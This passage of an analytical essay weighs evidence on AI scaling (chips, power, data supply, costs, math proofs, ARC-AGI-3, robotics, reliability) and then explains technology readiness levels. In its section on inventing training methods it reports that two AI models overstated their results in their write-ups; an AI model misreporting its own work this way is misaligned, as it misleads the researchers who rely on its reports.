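The evidence on chips is better. The 2024 study projected that the number of AI chips made each year would grow by 30 to 100% annually and that each new chip would be 44% faster than the year before, so the computing power produced each year would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold annually. Epoch AI now finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge of about sixfold in 2023. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, two-thirds of them that year. If sales keep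 growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million during 2027. The 2024 study estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require about 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide, because one laboratory could probably get only a fifth of them.

Power is growing quickly too, but the plans are less reassuring. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest site, run by Amazon for Anthropic in Indiana, at about 1,037 MW. The record has doubled roughly every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, the largest site would have about 3.6 GW by spring 2028, but the largest Epoch tracks for that date, a Microsoft site, would have under 2.3 GW. A gigawatt site can be built in about two years, so companies still have time to start larger ones for 2029. They can also link sites. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*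 (2026) reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW in total at the end of 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Half of that capacity would be enough for the 6 GW run.

Forecasts like OpenAI's are probably too high. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build only half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW, and only half of those to reach their planned power. A new gas or solar plant takes less than two years to complete, but an American transmission line typically takes ten years, and the average wait to connect a new plant to the grid recently reached five years. Uptime Institute counted 84 more giant proposals in the first half of 2026 and also found growing local opposition.

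For now, companies are training smaller models than their hardware would allow. The largest site by computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Under the same assumptions as the Mythos estimate, running it at full capacity for three months would provide nearly 10²⁸ FLOP. But companies need most of their chips to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving its products, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

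Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth in training compute. The length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, since a company that started later could use better chips and methods. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027. Once they stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in compute will fall to about 3.6-fold unless companies add chips faster.

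### How much text is left?

*Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate of the supply of human writing. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the estimate is about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the whole indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, though the figure could be as low as 100 trillion or, with private data, as high as 3,000 trillion.

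The dates depend on how much text a model needs. If a company trains a model on r tokens per weight, then C = 6ND gives D = √(rC/6). The Chinchilla rule sets r at about 20. Mixture-of-experts models need more. Vladimir Nesov's *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that a model using a thirtieth of its weights for each token needs about 240 tokens per active weight. The table shows what each ratio requires.

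| Training compute (FLOP) | Text needed at 20 tokens per weight | Text needed at 240 tokens per weight in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 66 trillion tokens | 230 trillion |
| 2 × 10²⁸ | 260 trillion | 890 trillion |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 820 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

Filtering removed about 85% of the tokens collected for FineWeb, a public web dataset. Equally strict filtering would reduce 500 trillion tokens to 75 trillion, about enough for one Chinchilla-style run at today's estimated scale. The sparse design saves a lot of compute but makes text run short sooner. Nesov expects the largest model of 2028 to have 4.5 times less text than it should, and the largest of 2031 to have 15 times less.

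#### Reading the same text again

The easiest remedy is to train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 in which up to about four passes were almost as good as new text. Further passes helped noticeably until about the sixteenth, and by the fortieth they no longer helped. Four passes over 75 trillion tokens would be equivalent to 300 trillion. That is enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP under the Chinchilla rule, but only about a tenth of what a sparse model would need for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

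After too many passes over the same text, a model can start to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises. Formulas that assume every extra pass helps, only less than the last, can't describe this rise, so *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. The penalty grows with the number of passes and is larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. Under this formula, extra compute is better used on a bigger model after a certain number of passes. Strong weight decay, which pulls the model's weights towards zero during training, cut this overfitting by about 70%.

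Nesov's projection combines both remedies. With a 15-fold shortage, the company trains on its text about four times and makes the model about four times larger than it would with unlimited text. Repeating text that many times still does little harm, so the 2031 model is possible despite the shortage, though less efficient.

Other methods of stretching text have brought modest gains. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, randomly hid parts of the text during training and found that this had the same effect as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Under the Chinchilla rule, that supports 1.7 times the compute, or about four months of compute growth. For later training that teaches a model long written reasoning, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that many passes over a small set of examples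 can beat one pass over a larger set, for the same number of training steps.

Images and video could add more training data. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, that comes to over 400 trillion tokens. But plausible values ranged from 2 to 290 tokens per image or second, and there was little evidence that training on more video would make a model better at reasoning or writing.

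### Data that models make

A model can also write its own training text. The main fear is model collapse, in which errors build up as models learn from other models' output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on the first one's output, and continued until the text became nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that adding each model's output to the human text, instead of replacing the human text with it, largely avoided the damage; this is also much closer to what a company would do.

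There is also evidence that synthetic data helps. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* cites work from 2024 in which models rephrased web pages, as an alternative to repeating the originals. Sevilla and colleagues note that small models trained on carefully made synthetic text have matched larger ones trained on web pages, and that Meta used synthetic data to improve Llama 3.1's use of tools and handling of long texts. Synthetic data works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a company can generate a thousand programs, run them, and keep those that pass their tests.

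The compute needed to generate training text might be manageable. In the 2024 study's rough calculation, a model that reasons step by step uses ten times the compute per answer and answers as well as a model trained with ten times the compute. It could therefore write suitable text for a successor ten times its scale, using about as much compute as training that successor. This would double the total compute needed, which would set a company back about five months at the current growth rate. When the study came out, though, nobody had shown that this worked for pretraining frontier models, and imperfect checking of the text could make the gains level off.

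RL tasks could also replace some of the missing text, since the model generates most of the tokens. If a model with a trillion active weights makes 16 attempts at each problem, with 12,000 tokens per attempt, and generating and learning from each token takes about eight operations per weight, then one round of training on one problem takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Using 10²⁷ FLOP would take 65 million problems, if each were useful for ten rounds. With attempts of a million tokens, as for a long agent task, 800,000 problems would be enough.

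The second number looks manageable for companies that already pay suppliers to build practice environments, though a day-long task is much harder to write and grade than an arithmetic problem. There is no public count of usable tasks. If RL mostly draws out abilities that a model already has, as *Slowdown After 2028* suggests it might, no number of tasks could fully replace the missing text.

### How many more tenfold increases can anyone pay for?

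By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed over $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, equipment and energy, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet accounted for over $1 trillion and Meta for over $800 billion. The total is a poor guide to next year's chip purchases, because $1.3 trillion of it is for leases that have yet to start, some of which last 30 years, and some of the rest is unrelated to data centres. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gives expected spending for 2026 as $745 billion. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

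The companies can't easily keep paying for this out of their own earnings. The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that the five companies' combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. However, a case study of Anthropic listed there concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

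The Indiana site cost about $35 billion when it held roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 for each. At that price, the 200,000 H100-equivalents in the Mythos estimate would cost $10 billion. At fivefold yearly growth, computing power increases tenfold in 17 months. Computing power per dollar has been rising by 49% a year, so a cluster ten times as powerful would cost about 5.7 times as much by then.

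| Largest training run (FLOP) | Date at fivefold growth | H100-equivalents for three months | Cost of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Late 2026 | 200,000 | $10 billion |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | Spring 2028 | 2 million | $57 billion |
| 1.3 × 10²⁹ | Autumn 2029 | 20 million | $320 billion |
| 1.3 × 10³⁰ | Early 2031 | 200 million | $1.8 trillion |

The first increase is clearly affordable. The second would be hard for any one company to afford, though the company could use the cluster to serve customers before and after the training run. The third would cost nearly twice what the world now spends on AI infrastructure in a year. So about two more tenfold increases seem affordable at the present pace. Training for nine months instead of three would allow a further threefold increase, and a company whose largest model really took 10²⁶ FLOP could afford one more tenfold increase.

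The supply of chips gives a similar date. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, and they had 15 to 20% of all working chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they keep growing a third faster than everyone else, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as world supply. Fourfold annual growth would then require spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of world output. Nesov expects the slowdown somewhat earlier, with the largest training run growing 15-fold from 2026 to 2028 but only 11-fold over the following three years.

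### What slower growth would mean for the strict version

Under the strict version, slower growth in compute means slower progress. If the largest cluster's budget stopped growing at $320 billion, better chips alone would take nearly six years to provide each further tenfold increase in compute. Each increase would still cut the reducible loss by about a third, but it would take four times as long. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly estimates that progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years.

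The strict version therefore supports a forecast of either quite soon or much later. Suppose a strict believer is sure that some target, such as automating most office work, needs between one and six more tenfold increases, and thinks each number equally likely. Two of the six increases arrive by autumn 2029, so the chance of reaching the target within three years is one in three, or about 11 percentage points a year. After that, the chance falls to about 3 points a year, and the last increase doesn't arrive until the early 2050s.

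The main way around the limit on money is for revenue from AI to fund its growth. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, and a system that could do a good part of their work would justify spending on far larger clusters. But that system would have to exist before the money ran short, so this argument mostly supports people who already expect such a system soon.

The middle version is less affected, because companies can keep improving their methods with a fixed stock of chips, though probably more slowly. A slowdown hardly affects the broad version, which doesn't specify a pace.

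If spending levels off around 2030 and progress slows with it, critics will probably say that deep learning has failed, while supporters will probably say that it has run short of money. The plot of loss against compute that Raschka asked for could help settle the disagreement by showing whether the last few models still fell on the predicted curve.

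## Abilities that scale was said not to give

Critics of scaling have usually named something that bigger models could not do. By December 2026 some of those predictions had failed badly, while others still had no good test. Even when a model clearly passes a test, the result doesn't always support the strict version of the scaling claim, because companies also added training stages, tools and memory in the meantime.

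### Mathematics that was not in the training text

Open problems are a fair test of the complaint that language models only retrieve and recombine patterns, since nobody has written down the answers. In December 2024 the median AI researcher in the survey that Todd cites expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve something on the level of a Millennium Prize problem. (There are seven of these, each carrying a prize of $1 million.)

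Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents reached it in 88 hours, though a good deal of human research came first. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett) reports that rumours about the proof's origins were already circulating among mathematicians, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

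A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might be combined, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. They released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean community announced its "full confidence" in the result the next day. There was no paper explaining the argument. Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic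 Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) puts the proof's length at more than 250,000 pages.

On 4 December OpenAI published six papers in which AI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also matches that sphere smoothly, without creases. Lean has accepted a proof that one space is a counterexample, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the papers give infinitely many.

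These are the best-known of many such cases. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. It also checks whether AI mostly finds counterexamples, which might need more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

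Chollet could reply that the models were still recombining existing ideas, and to some extent they were. OpenAI gave two proofs of the four-dimensional result. The one that Lean has not yet checked uses "lasagna modules", a tool that Kim Morrison developed with two colleagues, and follows a research programme that Morrison helped to shape. Morrison (2026) welcomes this in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* But human mathematicians also build on each other's tools. If recombining old ideas is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then being unable to do anything else is much less limiting than it sounded.

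A stronger objection is that people still chose much of the direction. In an earlier attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Claude failed but found a new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Anthropic calls that result an "unintended byproduct" of the original request. In November Alpöge steered the model, and the published accounts don't show how far it would have got alone.

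It is unclear how much of this came from scale. Pachocki links the mathematics to a pretraining loss of about 0.76, which suggests that better prediction mattered. But the models also had reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers, long reasoning, and software that lets many agents work together for days. GPT-3 had none of these. Nobody has published an experiment that separates the causes by giving a 2026 base model the reasoning training of 2024 and a 2024 base model the training of 2026. The results are strong evidence for the broad version, are compatible with the middle one, and give little support to the strict version as it stood in 2023.

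### Games without instructions

The third and latest version of Chollet's own test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games on a grid. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to try actions, work out what those actions do, and plan. People can solve all the games. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, on ddxgz's personal site, reports that GPT-5.5, then a leading model, scored 0.43%.

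The later scores below are from ARC Prize's *Results*, the leaderboard of the organisation that runs the tests.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September 2026 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
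| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November 2026 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The first version of the test stayed hard for AI for about five years, until o3 did well on it. The third stayed hard for less than six months. Chollet's argument would fail if nobody could invent puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. People still can, but each new set stays hard for less time.

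Inkling 2 Small is an exception, scoring nearly as high as Sonnet 5.5 on the second version but almost nothing on the third. Perhaps its developers trained it on many puzzles in the older format, which would fit Chollet's complaint that training data can produce a high score without much general ability. It is also smaller than the leading models, so size may explain the gap instead.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has the best evidence on what the added methods contributed, because it tests one model in two harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. In the other harness, it kept its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed the history when it grew too long, and it scored 99.9% at a lower cost.

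Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With only its notes, Astra scored 17.5% at the low reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With its earlier reasoning preserved, it scored 96.7% even with the reasoning setting at "none".

Software around a weaker model can help almost as much. By late July, a system called Tycho had solved every public ARC-AGI-3 game for about $3,000, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Tycho has a model build a runnable simulation of each game and try to prove the simulation wrong before planning with it. The public games are a weaker test because anyone can study them in advance, but Tycho solved them five weeks before Astra's release.

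Astra's results give some support to both Chollet and Marcus. Astra invented a compact algebraic shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves, and when it could run code, it wrote separate solvers for mazes, combat and moving patrols. That looks a lot like searching for a program that fits the examples. But no engineer built a symbolic part into the network, so the result counts against the claim that a neural network needs one. The result challenges LeCun's claim less, because these games are deterministic and have clear goals, as ARC Prize points out, and a glass sliding across a table is much harder to predict.

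### Learning from a few examples

Sutskever complained that models need far more practice than people do, and in one sense this is obviously true. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest in training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. Chinchilla was trained on roughly a trillion words, or 10,000 times as many, and newer models have been trained on more.

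The comparison favours AI if it starts after pretraining. About 500 members of the public tried the ARC-AGI-3 games, and for each level the organisers took the median number of actions among the people who finished it. Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in this way even after AI could finish the games.

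So a model can learn slowly in its weights and quickly within a single session. Defenders of present methods often argue that pretraining stands in for evolution as well as childhood, so the 10,000-fold comparison is unfair. Sutskever answered in the November 2025 interview that evolution might explain why people see and walk well, but mathematics and programming are too recent for it to have prepared anyone for them. People still learn them from little practice, which he takes as a sign of a better way of learning.

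ARC-AGI-3 doesn't refute Sutskever, because he was thinking of skills that take a hundred hours to learn. People got through about nine of its games in a 90-minute session, so each game takes about ten minutes to pick up. An obvious next step would be to lengthen the games until people need days to master them, and check whether the models keep their lead.

### Learning after release

A released model has fixed weights, so unlike a person, it does not gradually change as it works. Three substitutes are in common use: a long context (all the text the model can read at once), notes that the model writes and looks up later, and a new version of the model every few months.

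A long context works well for facts. Someone who reads and hears 5,000 words an hour takes in about 10 million words in a working year, or about 13 million tokens. Millidge expects sparse attention to allow contexts of over 10 million tokens, so a model might soon be able to hold roughly the whole record of a year's work in its context, though this would be expensive. It is less clear whether the model would then be as good as someone who had done the work for a year, since people don't learn to play the violin by reading a full record of a violinist's lessons.

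Notes use fewer resources but lose more information, as in Patel's saxophone lessons. Astra's two scores come close to testing this experimentally, because it solved fewer of the games with only its notes than with its own earlier reasoning. In this case, better record-keeping solved the problem without changing the weights.

New releases also come quickly. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists the releases of GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 within eleven weeks. A company can use each release to fix common mistakes, but it won't retrain its main model to learn one accounting firm's spreadsheet preferences.

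Researchers have also tried updating a model's weights after release. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model generate training material from a passage and then trained it on that material. They used RL to reward material that led to better answers after training. The model then answered 47.0% of questions about the passages correctly without seeing them again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell as it trained on more passages one after another.

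*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, presents a way to reduce the forgetting. One copy of the model is given a worked example and acts as the teacher. A second copy attempts the task without the example, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's. The second copy learns from text in its own style, which harms its other abilities less than copying an expert's text would. In the experiments, a single model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

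Both methods use gradient descent and ordinary language models, so if continual learning comes this way, the broad version clearly holds and the middle one probably does too. It may well not come this way, because learning several skills in a laboratory is much easier than learning from months of mixed, unlabelled experience in which some of the feedback is wrong. Patel's test, a model that picks up an office job as easily as a person does, would take months to run, whereas public evaluations usually last hours or days.

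### Robots

LeCun's prediction about physical skill has held up best. At the summit in 2026, he could still say that nobody had a domestic robot, months after language models had begun to show almost all the other abilities that scale was said not to give.

Scaling laws do appear in robotics. Lin, Hu and colleagues, in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), collected over 40,000 human demonstrations of simple tasks such as pouring water, and tested the trained robots in new rooms with new objects. Performance improved as a rough power law in the number of different rooms and objects in the training data, but extra demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping. Guided by these results, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to reach success rates of about 90% on two tasks.

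A 90% success rate is poor for a robot pouring water. If failures halve each time the number of training rooms quadruples, cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% takes 100 times as many rooms, and getting to 0.1% takes 10,000 times as many. The arithmetic is similar for language models, but their developers could start with the text on the internet, whereas people have to collect most robot data by hand.

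Companies have tried two ways around this. Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up, began with a model already trained on images and text. Its π0.5 model, from April 2025, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, after training on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in homes. Nearly all the training examples in the first stage came from other sources, including the web and other kinds of robot. This is some evidence against LeCun's view that language models contribute almost nothing to physical work.

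The other way is to collect far more data. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI reported training on 270,000 hours of real manipulation, and found that its models, once large enough, kept improving predictably with more data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, by LeCun's estimate. Generalist's robots therefore had around 17 times as much experience, and their demonstrations consisted of packing and assembling things at a workbench. The hours aren't really comparable, since a child's include sight, touch and a whole body. But the gap is large enough that Sutskever's complaint about practice seems more serious in robotics than in mathematics.

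These results are from 2024 and 2025, when robot models were much smaller than the leading language models, so they are weak evidence of how well a robot model as large as those could perform. They do suggest that physical skill improves with scale, and that a lack of data limits it more than a lack of chips.

### Reliability and judgement

Marcus expected larger models to fail less often but never to become dependable. METR's 50% time horizon is a poor test of this because it only requires a model to succeed half the time. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that this rate is fine for a programmer who reviews the output and keeps the successes. A company might need 95% to 99.9% when the output goes straight to a customer.

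Toby Ord has suggested a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Under this model, an agent that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would reach 95% only on tasks of about 70 minutes, 99% on tasks of 14 minutes and 99.9% on tasks of less than a minute and a half. These figures could be too low, because real agents sometimes catch their own mistakes. In the same model, however, whenever the task length for 50% success doubles, the lengths for the higher success rates double too. Contrary to Marcus's prediction, reliability would then improve as fast as other abilities, though from a much lower starting point.

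Data from real work are less encouraging. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal horizons from OpenAI and Google with those expected from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the expected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated.

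Some of this gap may exist because METR's human times are close to a new hire's. Experienced employees work faster, and measuring against their times makes an AI's horizon look shorter. That could plausibly explain a several-fold gap, but a 33-fold gap probably also reflects work with unclear goals and no automatic way to check the result.

The measurements have become less precise. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative. The interval was wide because METR had few very long tasks and the model could do most of them. METR had also only guessed how long many of the longest tasks would take a person.

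*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would make them 2.3 times too long or too short. The growth rate is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

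In November, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

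Like the speed-up in mathematics and programming, this fits the idea that RL on checkable answers produced many of the recent gains. It also gives critics their best remaining argument, since much valuable work has no answers that can be checked. But the result covers only one point in time, and the models are improving quickly. Until METR repeats the same tasks on later models, nobody can tell whether this is a lasting limit or a lag of a year.

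### Inventing a training method

If present methods lack something, a person or an AI has to invent it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether two models could come up with a training method as good as a recent one that human researchers had found and the models had not seen. Epoch AI gave the models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

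Kirgis and colleagues found much the same in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents completed all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. R&D World, apparently describing the same study, reports that in six-day runs with $3,000 budgets, the agents kept pursuing weak hypotheses and had trouble using reviewers' feedback.

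Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) is evidence to the contrary. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so the test measured only how well a model chose experiments and drew conclusions from them. On eight open-ended research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt by any of 24 human experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models matched the best experts in about June 2026, around three and a half months before Opus 5.5.

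The results disagree partly because Opus 5.5 is newer than both of Epoch's original models, and partly because the tasks differ. *TasteVal* rewards ruling things out efficiently, which lets a good experimenter make steady progress towards a known goal. Epoch's models had to think of an approach that was not on the list. So far, AI seems much better at refining methods than at inventing them.

Anthropic's faster progress is compatible with this, since good refinement alone might double a company's speed. The public can't check how much AI contributed because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

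### If AI supplies the missing piece

Suppose Sutton is right that no model can go much further without a way to keep learning, and an AI agent then finds that way. The strict version of the scaling claim would be false, because scaling up the existing methods was not enough, but a prediction of fast progress would still be correct.

The critics' forecasts assume that people do the inventing. If human researchers would find an idea after ten years on average, with the same chance of success every year, they have a 26% chance of finding it within three years. That chance rises to 45% if AI makes the search twice as fast, and to 78% if AI makes it five times as fast. Patel's shortened forecast seems to rest on similar reasoning.

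Progress in mathematics is only limited evidence that AI will greatly speed up the search for better training methods. The two fields are similar in that people had been waiting for ideas in both, and a training method can also be scored, by training a model and measuring its loss. But Lean can check a proof with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a large model. If some of the most valuable methods show their advantage only at large scale, AI agents with many good ideas would still have to wait for chips. They might also discard the best idea after a disappointing small test, as human researchers would.

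So a forecaster who expects automated discovery should watch how much compute companies set aside for experiments and whether scores like Epoch's 15% are rising. Improvement in these scores is getting harder to measure. Epoch also tried two newer models, which did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. Each laboratory could avoid this problem by testing models on methods it has never published. For example, OpenAI could give a new model its 2023 recipe, keep everything later out of the training data, and see how many of OpenAI's later improvements the model rediscovers.

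## How technology readiness levels work, and their adaptation to machine learning

Engineers use technology readiness levels (TRLs) to judge whether a system is ready for use, which high test scores do not show. A hospital choosing software to read scans, for example, needs to know whether the software has worked in a hospital. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, drew up the first seven levels in 1974, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. NASA did not formally define them until 1989, which may be why National Academies Press' *NASA Technology Readiness Levels* dates the scale to the 1980s. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) published the nine definitions that most organisations now follow.

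In 1999 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommended in *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* that the whole defence department adopt TRLs or something similar. The department, whose Air Force Research Laboratory already used them, generally agreed. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues explain in *AI Watch* (2022) that the European Commission later adapted the scale's wording slightly for Horizon 2020, its research funding programme.

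The levels help managers decide when to build a product around a new technology. The US Navy faced this decision with its Virginia-class submarine. A conventional periscope takes up a column of space through every deck and largely determines where the control room goes. A new kind sent its pictures down a cable, which gave the designers much more freedom, but they would have had to redesign the submarine drastically if it had failed. The Navy tested it at sea in 1992 and 1993, which brought it to TRL 9, and did not make it a requirement until 1995.

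If a technology is less mature than the product needs, managers can wait for it, lower the requirements so that an older technology can meet them, or start anyway and finish developing the technology along the way. The Air Force laboratory considered TRL 6 an acceptable risk for launching a weapon programme, and TRL 7 for starting detailed engineering. Most of the leading companies that GAO studied waited for TRL 8.

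### The nine levels

The levels differ mainly in where people gathered the evidence. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues group them into laboratory work, tests in a "relevant environment" (one that resembles or simulates real conditions) and real operation. The example in the table is an invented AI system that reads handwritten prescriptions for pharmacies.

| Where the evidence comes from | Level | What people have done | Example |
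|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 1 | Observed the basic principles | Researchers find that a neural network can learn the shapes of letters |
| Laboratory | 2 | Formulated a use | Somebody proposes reading prescriptions this way |
| Laboratory | 3 | Proved the concept by experiment | A network reads drug names in a public collection of handwriting |
| Laboratory | 4 | Made the parts work together | The reader, a drug database and a dose checker process sample forms |
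| Relevant environment | 5 | Tested the combined parts in realistic conditions | The system processes old prescriptions from several pharmacies, stains included |
| Relevant environment | 6 | Demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions | Pharmacists use a prototype in a mock pharmacy |
| Real operation | 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in the real setting | One pharmacy tries it on live prescriptions, and staff check every result |
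| Real operation | 8 | Completed and qualified the system | The finished product passes its tests and the regulator approves it |
| Real operation | 9 | Proved the system in use | Pharmacies rely on it every day |

Mankins's early description of the scale already includes AI. He gives a "fuzzy logic" flight controller, tested in a laboratory on simulated inputs, as an example of TRL 4, and a new AI tool working in mission control as an example of TRL 9.

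### How assessors reach a rating

An assessor must first decide what to rate, for what use, and across how wide a range of tasks. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues plot that range on a separate axis. The assessor then lists the parts the system can't work without and finds the most realistic setting in which each has succeeded, ignoring plans and failed demonstrations.

The system gets the rating of its least mature essential part. If the prescription reader has worked in a live pharmacy but the dose checker has only ever processed sample forms, the product is at TRL 4. Averaging the two ratings would overstate the product's readiness, because a pharmacy can't safely use the reader without the checker.

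An improved version of a technology needs its own rating. In NASA's example, an idea for a much better fuel cell starts at TRL 1 while the existing fuel cell stays at 9. Mankins says an upgrade should restart at whatever level is appropriate. This seldom matters for a fuel cell, which may stay the same for decades, but it matters much more in AI, where companies often replace a model within months.

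### Do low ratings predict trouble?

The best-known evidence comes from the 1999 study. GAO asked managers to rate how ready 23 technologies had been when they entered a product's design, 19 from five weapon programmes and four from companies. Programmes whose key technologies were at levels 6 to 8 at launch met their targets or were on course to, while military programmes that accepted technologies at level 5 or below had large overruns. The report gives final or current figures for four products.

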